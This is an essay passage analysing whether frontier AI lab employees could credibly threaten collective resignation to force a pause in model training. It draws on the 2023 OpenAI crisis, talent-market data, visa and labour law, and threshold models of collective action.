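Most of this testimony comes from people with something to defend. Toner and McCauley were explaining a decision that had cost them their board seats. Nadella was protecting Microsoft's investment, and Sutskever still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI. They testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich themselves. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury ruled on Musk's claims, not on whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

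The two readings are compatible, and much of each is true. The directors handled the dismissal badly enough that staff were right to object. But the staff asked for much more than a fair process. They demanded that every director leave, without knowing what the directors knew, when they could have demanded to see the evidence or called for an independent investigation before the dismissal became final.

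### What a threat for a pause could copy

The directors never ordered a pause, so the episode doesn't show how OpenAI's staff would have reacted to one. But the staff did defeat a decision that their board had the legal right to make. If a board halted training and employees disliked it, they could send a similar letter.

The same threat is harder to use to get a pause. In 2023 the staff had leverage because their work could move elsewhere. One scholar quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) pointed out that removing Altman might shift the work out of OpenAI without slowing it. That gave directors who cared about how AI was developed a reason to give in, but it also gives staff who want a pause a reason to hesitate before threatening to leave, and their managers will be quick to point this out.

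Researchers who resigned to force a pause would also struggle to find an employer like Microsoft. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's staff to go to his competitors, and Courthouse News reported that he had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's xAI. He was willing to spend $25 billion because he wanted the staff's work to continue. It is hard to think of a company that would spend as much on people who had just refused to do that work. A university or a charity might take some of them, for far lower pay.

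Nearly everyone signed in 2023 partly because people with different motives wanted the same outcome. Some admired Altman, some distrusted Microsoft and some wanted to sell their shares. The executives were on their side too, so no one had to hide the organising from a manager. A demand to stop training would divide many of these people, and most of the executives and investors would oppose it. The companies are also much bigger now. OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, and 97% of them would be about 7,760 people. A threat to resign for a pause would have to rely on a smaller number of people who were hard to replace.

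Staff protecting a promised pause could make a demand almost as simple as "Bring back Altman" by naming one training run and a date by which it must be off. A demand to "slow down" would need definitions that managers and staff could argue over for months. Making the result last would be harder. Altman's return settled who ran OpenAI, but managers can restart a training run once the signers have calmed down. Staff may therefore do better to demand a change in who decides, such as giving an outside inspector access to the company's computers and the power to keep a run switched off.

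Staff could also threaten to resign to defend a board instead of removing one. If directors ordered a halt and the chief executive and investors tried to force them out, the people who run the company's largest training jobs could promise to leave if the directors were removed. The investors would then gain much less by winning. The directors would first have to explain their reasons to those people and find money that did not depend on an investor who wanted them gone. OpenAI's directors had done neither, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

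## Who would hire those who leave, and what stops people from leaving

OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave together in 2023 because one company was willing to hire all of them. A researcher who resigns in late 2026 can choose among several rivals and a growing number of well-funded start-ups, but most of these want particular people or small teams, and few could hire a whole workforce.

### Meta's 2025 recruitment

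Meta provides the best evidence of what a rival will pay. In the spring of 2025 its models were falling behind those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In June it bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) described the plan as a bet that unlimited capital, top talent and computing power would win the race. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approached many of the researchers Meta wanted to hire himself.

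OpenAI lost the most people. When Zuckerberg announced the division on 30 June, he named 11 researchers and engineers who had joined it. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, and one each from Anthropic and Sesame, a start-up that makes voice assistants. Fortune (2025) had reported four of the OpenAI hires two days earlier, including Jiahui Yu, who led OpenAI's perception team, and Shengjia Zhao. Meta hired more people over the summer.

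People still dispute how much Meta offered. That June, Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few people in senior roles had offers of about that size, and that the sums were total pay packages, not signing bonuses. Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman wanted the people who left to look mercenary, and Bosworth was talking to thousands of employees who might have asked for the same pay.

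Matt Deitke, a researcher in his early twenties, reportedly turned down $125 million from Meta and then accepted $250 million. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package that the Wall Street Journal valued at up to $1.5 billion. That total assumed top bonuses and an exceptional performance by Meta's shares, according to a summary of the Journal's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Meta called the description of the offer inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum. Meta probably offered a handful of people hundreds of millions of dollars and most of its recruits far less, but none of the contracts has become public.

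OpenAI responded by offering its staff more money. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told them in a memo that he felt as if someone had broken into their home, and that the company was revising pay. In August it promised one-off bonuses, some worth millions, to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. According to OODA Loop, he argued that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and said his staff were staying anyway.

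Neither company appears to have changed its research plans to keep anyone. OpenAI paid people more instead, an option that Gehlbach's model leaves out. Amodei's rule makes it harder for Anthropic to do the same, so a researcher there who threatens to leave over safety may be a little harder to buy off.

Deitke and Tulloch both turned Meta down at first and later accepted. Ilya Sutskever rejected Meta's approach to buy Safe Superintelligence, the start-up he founded after leaving OpenAI, and Meta hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross, instead.

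Some recruits left within weeks. The Verge's *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* reported that Ethan Knight had left the division's core research group, and that two other recruits, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, had apparently never started there. Business Insider counted at least eight departures from the wider division in its first two months, according to TipRanks, though most of those who left had worked at Meta for years. Within days of arriving, Zhao reportedly threatened to return to OpenAI and signed the paperwork to do so. Meta then made him the division's chief scientist. If the reports are right, his threat worked, but granting a title is a much smaller concession than pausing a training run.

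In August 2025 Meta also stopped hiring for the division, except in critical roles, while it planned its 2026 budget. The freeze would have made threats to quit less convincing when they came from staff elsewhere who were counting on an offer from Meta.

### Start-ups that hire leavers

Researchers who don't want to join a rival can start one, and investors have funded such companies generously. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in late 2024. Its valuation later reached $30 billion, although it had only about 50 employees in July 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) called this the largest first round in Silicon Valley's history. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos helps to run, started in November 2025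 with $6.2 billion and staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta.

Investors kept putting large sums into new AI labs in 2026. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, raised $1.03 billion for AMI Labs in Paris. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence was worth $5.1 billion after its first funding round, according to Nolan. In October, Flapping Airplanes, a lab less than a year old that wants to train AI with less data and computing power, raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, four times its January valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*).

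The newcomers have had trouble keeping staff. Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, all from the founding team, went back to OpenAI, and at least two more researchers left the same week. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told her staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati had fired him on the Wednesday. Murati gave her staff a different reason, and Simo said OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns. If Simo's account is right, Zoph was fired for saying he might leave, and anyone who threatens to resign alone runs the same risk.

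They did not stay at OpenAI for long either. By September, Zoph was at Google and Metz was at Meta. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) had reported Metz's hiring in August. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, and Axios cited a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI.

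Kahn and Goldman wrote that start-ups lose people even with billions in the bank, partly because they can't offer many employees the cash that Meta, Google and OpenAI pay. Start-up shares might one day be worth more, but they are riskier and take longer to sell. Start-ups also struggle to get enough chips for research, and some have no product. One former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures had more to do with money than anything else.

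Investors remained interested in Thinking Machines after it lost co-founders. In September 2026 the company was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the valuation at $40 billion or more, over three times the July 2025 figure.

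A team of ten who resign together could therefore find a new employer, or raise the money to start a company, fairly easily. It would be much harder for 500 people. If each were paid $1 million a year, pay alone would use up half of a $1 billion funding round in the first year, before any spending on computing power. By comparison, the start-up Thinking Machines has about 100 employees. Only a company as rich as Microsoft, Google or Meta could offer to hire all 500, as Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023.

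A start-up's plans also matter to someone who leaves over safety. Sutskever has said that Safe Superintelligence might release nothing until it finds a fundamentally better way to make powerful models safe. Thinking Machines' flagship model is open-weight, so nobody can recall it.

### How often researchers move

The best figures on how long staff stay come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology. It counted how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later. The middle column below gives its results, as reported in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The last column converts them to a yearly rate, assuming people left at a steady pace.

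| Company | Still there after two years | Leaving each year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

For comparison, SignalFire (2026) put yearly turnover among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%. That figure covers long-serving staff as well as recent recruits, who tend to leave sooner, so turnover at Anthropic and DeepMind may have been ordinary. At Anthropic's rate, if a tenth of its recent recruits resigned together, the company would lose about as many of them in one day as it normally does in a year.

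SignalFire also compared how often engineers moved in each direction. Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic were eight times as likely as moves the other way, and between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire found some of this unsurprising, since Anthropic was the fashionable newcomer and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

These numbers predate Meta's campaign, and DeepMind has done worse since. Of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold2 paper, 13 have left, according to Nolan. DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Keenable's *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gives way to a 2026 exodus*, which was compiled automatically, includes 41 reported moves between eight labs from January 2025 to early September 2026. It covers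 only people well known enough to make the news, so it is a poor guide to how many people moved.

Money has not done much to keep researchers from leaving. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind today's language models, along with part of his start-up's team. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that he left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares in a company that had not yet gone public, which Google could not. Anthropic lost this advantage when its shares began trading in November.

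A researcher's threat to resign over safety is more credible if they could move to a developer they consider safer. A worried researcher at OpenAI or DeepMind can threaten to go to Anthropic, which many researchers consider more careful. A worried researcher at Anthropic may believe that every other frontier developer is worse, so even a large offer from a rival does less to make their threat credible.

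### What holds people back

Most share awards vest over several years, so people who leave early lose part of their pay unless their next employer compensates them for it.

Visas are a bigger obstacle for some people. In the United States, the main visa for skilled workers, the H-1B, requires an employer's sponsorship. If the job ends, the holder usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, switch to a different status or leave the country. Moving to a rival is fairly simple, because the holder can start work as soon as the new employer files a petition. A university can also sponsor a researcher. But someone who wants to spend a year campaigning for a pause, or deciding what to do next, will usually need another legal basis for staying.

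The rules on permanent residence also make it easier to move to another AI company than to leave the field. Once the final application has been pending for 180 days, an applicant can change employers without starting again, but the new job has to be in the same or a similar occupation. An engineer who trains models for OpenAI can move to Meta to do the same work, but puts the application at risk by taking a job in politics. Britain's Skilled Worker visa also depends on a sponsor, while its Global Talent visa, which some leading researchers hold, does not.

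A non-compete clause forbids an employee to work for a rival for some time after leaving. California law makes these clauses void, so a researcher in San Francisco can resign from OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, but English courts will enforce one if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no wider than necessary. Fortune (2025) listed strict non-competes among the ways AI companies were trying to keep their researchers. Press reports that year said DeepMind had kept some of its British staff from joining rivals for six months, and some senior ones for a year, while continuing to pay them.

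British contracts also often require several months' notice. An employer can put someone who has resigned on "garden leave", which means paying them to stay at home until the notice runs out.

These restrictions make it harder to use a rival's offer as a threat, because the rival has to wait and the researcher's knowledge goes out of date in the meantime. They also give managers in London months to find replacements, while managers in San Francisco might have days. But they help anyone who wants a pause, because the field loses a year of work from a DeepMind researcher who spends that year at home on full pay. A non-compete also doesn't normally stop anyone from going to a university or a charity, so British contracts push leavers away from rivals, unlike American visa rules, which push leavers towards them.

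Attachment to colleagues keeps people in their jobs too. Training a large model takes months, and leaving halfway through hurts teammates more than the chief executive. Tulloch left Meta again in September 2026, and Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he had delayed his departure until Meta had launched its new models and assistant. He may have waited for his team's sake, or for a bonus. Either way, if a company always has a launch coming up, its researchers always have a reason to wait. When colleagues leave together, as some did at Thinking Machines, attachment can lead people to leave too.

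The last obstacle to leaving is the belief that a replacement would be less careful. This is a serious argument, and it is strongest for people who can block or delay something, such as a safety lead whose approval a launch requires. But an employer may not replace such a person at all. After Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the company broke up the long-term safety team he had helped lead.

The argument is much weaker for an engineer who makes training runs faster but has no say in whether they happen. The replacement may well worry less about AI, but makes no decisions that this would affect. The engineer's departure mostly changes how fast the work goes, and if the replacement is just as skilled, even that changes little after the first few months.

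The argument that a less careful researcher will replace anyone who resigns also gets weaker as more people leave. A company can replace one researcher in a few weeks, but if 50 resign from the same team, it may be unable to replace them for some time. So a researcher can consistently believe that resigning alone would do harm and that resigning with 49 colleagues would do good.

People with good outside offers don't always take them. In October 2026, Curi reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a rebellion inside their own companies. Clark, Golder and Golder's model suggests that such people would often leave without protesting, so these researchers may have expected to win, or cared more about the result than about their own time.

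### Joining a rival or leaving the industry

A researcher who moves from one frontier developer to another gets similar or better pay, nearly the same work, and plenty of chips. Leike went to Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued doing alignment research. A researcher who leaves the industry loses most of the pay and, in many cases, the chance to work on the most capable models. Top researchers told Axios that they cared deeply about access to computing power and influence over what gets built, and a university can offer little of either.

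This difference affects what managers and the public can learn from a resignation. If a rival pays $3 million a year and a university pays $200,000, someone who takes the university job shows that leaving the industry is worth at least $2.8 million a year to them. Someone who takes the rival's job may be just as worried, but an unworried colleague would make the same move for a raise.

A second example, with invented numbers, shows why resignations that require a sacrifice are both rarer and more informative. At a company with 1,000 researchers, 200 think its work is moving dangerously fast.

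| | Join a rival this year | Leave the industry this year |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 200 who are worried | 30 | 8 |
| Of the 800 who are not | 96 | 4 |
| Share of leavers who are worried | 24% | 67% |

Before anyone resigns, an outsider should put the chance that a given researcher is worried at 20%. That estimate should rise to only 24% if the researcher joins a rival, but to 67% if they leave the industry. However, only 12 people leave the industry, while 126 join rivals, so counting only those who leave the industry would miss 30 of the 38 worried people who resign.

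People who leave can also explain their reasons, and they are more convincing if they gave something up to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, but he did not know it would when he refused.

As researchers get richer, leaving the industry will become weaker evidence that they are worried about AI. Someone with $50 million can afford to teach, write or not work at all, so more people will leave because they are tired, and outsiders will find it harder to tell who left out of worry. Anthropic's share sale may therefore make leaving the industry more common and less persuasive.

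A joint threat to leave for rivals is easy to believe but does little for a pause. Leaving the industry would do more to slow the work, but managers have good reason to doubt that signers would go through with it, since so few people have. Signers could make the threat more believable by lining up university posts before they make the demand, or by getting a charity to guarantee two years' pay and a sponsor for those on visas.

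## Getting enough people to commit at the same time

Guaranteed pay would make it easier for a researcher to leave, but they still wouldn't know whether anyone else was leaving. So 300 people who would leave as a group may all stay, because each is waiting for the others to leave first.

### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Granovetter gave each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. This number depends on what the person stands to gain and lose. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. By the same reasoning, a researcher on a work visa should have a higher threshold than a rich colleague with a US passport.

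His main example is 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. The riot grows until all 100 have joined.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, someone would still break a window, but nobody else would be willing to join a single rioter, so the riot would end with one person.

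In Granovetter's general rule, F(x) is the share of the crowd whose thresholds are x or lower. If a share r has joined at one moment, a share F(r) will have joined at the next, and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. That happens at 100% in the original crowd and at 1% in the altered one, although their average thresholds are almost the same (49.50 and 49.51). Granovetter warned that inferring what people want from what their group does is therefore risky. If one researcher in a hundred quits over safety, the other 99 may be content to stay, or one more resignation might be enough to lead them all to quit.

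Real people don't apply their thresholds so exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who were more likely to join as the crowd approached their threshold, and who could also drop out again. In one version, a person joined about 45% of the time in each round when the crowd was one person short of their threshold, and about 12% of the time when it was ten short. A single gap in the thresholds is unlikely to stop such a crowd for long. A little randomness made the results more predictable, and it sometimes started a movement in a group that had too few people willing to go first. But the simulated people could change their minds without penalty. A researcher who resigns on impulse may not get the job back, so people are likely to be more careful about resigning than about joining a crowd.

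People may also hide what they want. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes the view a person would express in a secret ballot from the one they express in public. Pretending compromises people's integrity, but while a government looks strong, opposing it may hurt them more. So most of its opponents stay quiet, and nobody knows how many there are. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, and 16 months later he had fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

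Engineers who have doubts about a training run may likewise keep quiet in meetings. Managers will then overestimate their own support, and anyone trying to organise the doubters will underestimate theirs. But engineers may also be quiet because they like their work. An organiser can't use Kuran's theory to work out which is the case, and would need something like a secret ballot to find out.

### How a conditional pledge helps

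A conditional pledge lets people commit without going first. In Granovetter's terms, a pledge that binds at N signatures can succeed if at least N people have thresholds below N, because each of them would be acting with at least N − 1 others. Suppose someone offers a pledge that binds at 50 to the altered crowd, where the riot stopped because nobody had a threshold of 1. Fifty people have thresholds of 49 or lower, so they can all sign and then act together. The person with threshold 50 sees 50 people acting and joins, and the rest follow one by one.

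A pledge can't work if too few people would resign even as part of a large group. Some people who want a pause may also hold back from signing, hoping that others will give up their jobs to get it. Organisers can make each signature matter more by setting the threshold, N, close to the number of people they think are willing, but then a few refusals are enough to make the pledge fail.

Once a pledge has the required number of signers, each signer must still decide whether to keep the promise, and may again worry that the others won't. A pledge makes backing out embarrassing, especially if the names become public, but not impossible.

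Researchers who mainly want to slow AI work down have a good reason to wait until others will stop with them, but those who object to taking part whatever the effect can stop on their own. In a forum discussion of *Stop pushing the bus*, one commenter argued that anyone who thinks the work is dangerous can simply stop doing it. Another replied that this doesn't follow for a typical researcher, who might put the chance of catastrophe at around 10% and would be easy to replace.

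### The LessWrong proposal

In May 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, published *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a plan for such a pledge. The contributor asked for feedback and could not run the project. The idea came partly from biologists who had agreed not to create mirror life.

The plan begins with a survey asking staff at frontier developers whether they would publicly sign some version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them. Signers would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier developer made the same promise. The author left N and K open and suggested counting seven companies as frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

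Instead of resigning, signers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. In Hirschman's terms, these options are closer to a boycott than to exit, because the signers intend to return.

If the survey found enough support, organisers would build a secure website to collect pledges. People would sign with their real names and prove where they worked, but the site would keep the names secret. It would publish only a count for each company, with the companies disguised as "Org. A", "Org. B" and so on. The public would see how many people were willing to make a personal sacrifice, and signers would know when the trigger was close. Once every company reached N, the site would release the names and the stoppage would begin. Signers could revoke their pledges if their circumstances changed, and would be expected to do so if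 they left the company.

The author thought the plan could be useful even if it failed. A pledge that was never triggered would still be a stronger statement than an open letter. If hardly anyone signed, governments would have evidence that they shouldn't rely on the industry to restrain itself. That last inference is weak, because people might refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to self-regulation, such as a badly designed pledge or concerns about their visa.

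The proposal lists many reasons why researchers might not commit. They may think that their own work is harmless, or that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. They may fear for their jobs and reputations, or be unable to go months without pay. Those on H-1B visas could have to leave the country if they were fired. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. And some people won't take these risks for a stoppage they expect to achieve nothing.

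One commenter doubted that a stoppage would achieve much, because progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The commenter also wanted signers to commit to safety work, and worried about companies just behind the leaders. On an index of AI capabilities, OpenAI's best model then scored 160 and Meta's scored 155. The leading models were improving by 13.6 points a year, which put Meta a little over four months behind. The commenter estimated that the developers they trusted least were two to five months behind, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people at xAI to take part.

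The author replied that the companies still needed their researchers, though perhaps not for much longer, and that the plan already included Meta and xAI. But including them lets the company with the least worried staff block the pledge for everyone, because it requires N signers at every company. If 500 people sign at Anthropic and only three at xAI, nobody stops work. A pledge covering only the leading companies would avoid this, provided the stoppage was shorter than their lead. By the commenter's figures, a three-month stoppage would probably leave the leaders slightly ahead of Meta, though a less careful developer would still have gained ground.

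### Terms that would make managers believe it

Managers judging a pledge would want to know how many people must sign before it takes effect. If the number is too low, the company can cover for the people who stop work, but if it is too high, managers can expect the pledge never to take effect. Some signers would be much harder to replace than others, so organisers could also require, say, ten signatures from the team that runs the largest training jobs. Managers could then work out whom to promote, pay off or move.

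Publishing the number of signatures can also backfire. If only 12 people have signed after two months, potential signers and managers will both see that support is weak. It would be safer to keep the number secret until it reached some minimum.

A more basic weakness of the LessWrong pledge as a threat is that managers can't do anything to satisfy it. The stoppage begins when enough people have signed, whatever the companies have done by then. The website also hides the companies' names, so managers can't tell whether the 125 people at "Org. C" work for them. The plan might alarm the public and slow the work for a few months, but it isn't designed for bargaining with an employer.

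Another LessWrong post, *What if AI safety employees unionised*, describes something closer to a threat. Staff would sign identical agreements to resign if their company crossed stated red lines. A third party would keep the names secret and tell the employer how many people had signed. Managers would then know which lines not to cross and roughly how many staff they would lose if they crossed one.

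But if the red lines are too minor, nobody will believe that people would give up millions of dollars in unvested shares over them, and if they are too extreme, the signers may act too late. The post's author expected a company that didn't care about safety to look for ways to improve its models without technically crossing a line. For example, a company might get around a limit on the size of training runs by splitting one run into two. The third party could decide such cases, but signers would then have to trust its judgement with their careers.

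If a stoppage will last three months, managers know when their staff will be back and can use the time for work that doesn't need them. A year-long stoppage would hurt the company more, but fewer people could afford to take part, and those at the leading company would see rivals overtake their employer. Signers are most likely to break their promise at that point, since many joined the company because they wanted a careful developer in the lead. A stoppage that lasted until managers met a condition would put more pressure on them than one with a fixed end date, but signers couldn't know how much money they would need to save.

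Organisers also have to check that signers work where they say they do, without alerting their employers. The LessWrong author knew of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Without strict checks, pranksters can inflate the count, and the real signers may walk out to find that they are far fewer than they thought. But strict checks leave the organisers holding a list of people planning to stop work, which a hacker or a court order could expose. The post on unions mentions Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that contacts a lawyer only after a set number of people have named the same person. A pledge could use similar encryption to keep its list unreadable until enough people had signed.

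The LessWrong pledge doesn't explicitly forbid signers to join another developer. Its promise to do no capability work would rule this out during the K months but not afterwards, and a signer who moves to a rival before the trigger is only meant to revoke their pledge. An agreement to resign would need an explicit clause against joining other developers, or it could supply rivals with staff. The clause would put off people with good offers, and it would also remove one of managers' biggest fears about losing them, which is that they will join a rival. Signers might also disagree about which developers to list, since some people at OpenAI would want to keep the option of moving to Anthropic.

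The signers' promise would be hard to enforce. California's ban on non-competes covers most contracts that stop people from practising their profession, so a court there would probably not hold signers to the promise, and they would have to rely on one another's reputations. The promise would be easier to keep if a charity offered them work. However, the post on unions warns that hiring dozens of highly paid people at once could ruin a charity, and that the charity would have to give them real jobs.

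### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI company staff published on 28 July, has drawn far more support than any pledge to resign together. The public list had 1,134 signatures when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied it on launch day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines.

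The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down or say what they would do if the government ignored them. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause.

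OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios. Meta declined to comment, ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported. Signing carried little risk for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, because they were joining their managers in asking the government for help.

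That makes the signatures poor evidence that people would make a sacrifice. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that signers also disagreed about the danger. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately slowing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, was afraid of every future that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Clyde might consider pledging to stop work, but Hadfield seems to have little reason to.

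The wording was vague partly so that all of them could sign. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the organisers had balanced saying enough against getting important people to sign about as well as they could. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development halted, complained that they had played down the risk of extinction. Both could be right, and anyone organising a pledge to stop work would face a harder version of the same trade-off.

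Only a minority of staff signed even this mild request. Mowshowitz quoted estimates, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These shares are rough, and not everyone who didn't sign opposed the letter, since some may never have seen it. But 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may just have wanted privacy, but any who feared their employers would be more afraid to sign a threat to resign.

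Suppose one in ten of the launch-day signers would also pledge to stop work. That fraction is a guess, but it gives about 53 people at Anthropic, 33 at OpenAI, 19 at Google and 6 at Meta. Under the LessWrong rule, a requirement of just 20 people per company would not be met at Google or Meta, even without considering xAI or the Chinese developers.

The letter may still make a pledge easier to organise. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it would help create common knowledge, meaning that people know their colleagues are worried and know that their colleagues know this too. Before July, an engineer at Google who wanted a slowdown could only guess how many others did. Now they can read hundreds of names and the comments some signers left. An organiser could start with those people and ask each one privately what they would give up.

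At least one signer has since resigned. Jacob Coxon, who was on the launch-day list as an Anthropic employee, left in September and urged researchers at AI companies to do the same, Fortune reported. Colleagues learn from a public resignation like this that one person has left, but someone who would leave only with 50 others still doesn't know whether that many are willing.

### What the law protects

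In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. In 1962, the Supreme Court sided with seven workers who had been fired for walking out because their machine shop was freezing. A demand to stop training a model is hard to fit under this law, because it mainly concerns the company's product and the public. Another part of the Act protects people who stop work because of abnormally dangerous conditions, but only if the danger is at their own workplace.

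Staff would have a better case if they tied the demand to their own jobs, for instance by asking for the right to refuse dangerous projects without losing pay or shares. The law doesn't usually oblige a company to negotiate over business strategy, but the company may agree to, so the post on unions goes too far in saying that unions can't negotiate over it. The Act also doesn't cover supervisors. A commenter on the post pointed out that leading a research team doesn't automatically make someone a supervisor, because the test is whether they have real authority to, for example, hire, discipline or direct others. The post's author added that Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer, disagreed with much of the post's pessimism and had persuaded them that a union was possible.

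Strikers in the US can also lose their jobs without being fired, because a 1938 Supreme Court ruling lets employers permanently replace people who strike over economic demands. Those strikers can return only when suitable jobs open up. An employer does have to take back people who strike over its illegal labour practices.

American law generally doesn't protect people who stay at work, collect their pay and refuse part of the job. So the gentlest option in the LessWrong plan, coming to work but doing only safety research, may be the easiest for an employer to punish. Most staff are free to resign together, but they have no right to return. California forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to break the law, but training a very large model is usually legal, so this rule usually wouldn't protect a researcher who refused to do it.

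British law protects strikers only if their union holds a ballot and gives notice, and the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. The employer then can't fairly dismiss people for joining the strike. Union members who walk out without their union's backing usually lose the right to claim unfair dismissal. Google DeepMind staff tried to form a union in May 2026 amid anger over military contracts (Fortune, 2026). To get this protection, they would have to present any strike for a pause as a dispute about their own work. British tribunals have accepted that a belief about climate change can count as a protected philosophical belief, and might accept one about AI. If they did, an employer couldn't punish someone for holding the belief, but it wouldn't have to excuse them from the work.

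British law is more generous than American law in one respect, because it protects employees who take appropriate steps to shield themselves "or other persons" from serious and imminent danger. In 1999 an appeal tribunal decided that "other persons" could include the public, in the case of a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. Nobody has tested the rule on AI, and a tribunal would probably not accept that a model due next year was an imminent danger. An engineer who refused to restart a training run because its containment had failed that morning would have a much better claim.

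## How much a company loses when researchers leave

An employer may be legally allowed to replace people who stop work but unable to do so in practice. How hard researchers are to replace depends first on what they take with them.

### What a researcher takes away

People who leave an AI company have to hand back its code and documents, but they keep the knowledge they never wrote down, which sociologists call tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that none of them got it working from written information alone. The teams that succeeded had all been in touch with people who had already built one.

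Training a large AI model takes similar know-how. An engineer may remember that a setting which looked harmless in small tests ruined a large run six weeks in. The company will have logs of the failed run, but a newcomer wouldn't know which of many thousands of logs to read.

Senior researchers also decide which experiments to run. A company has far more ideas than it can test at full scale, so these researchers have to guess from small tests which ideas will still work in a large model. If the people who guess well leave, the company uses more of its chips on ideas that fail.

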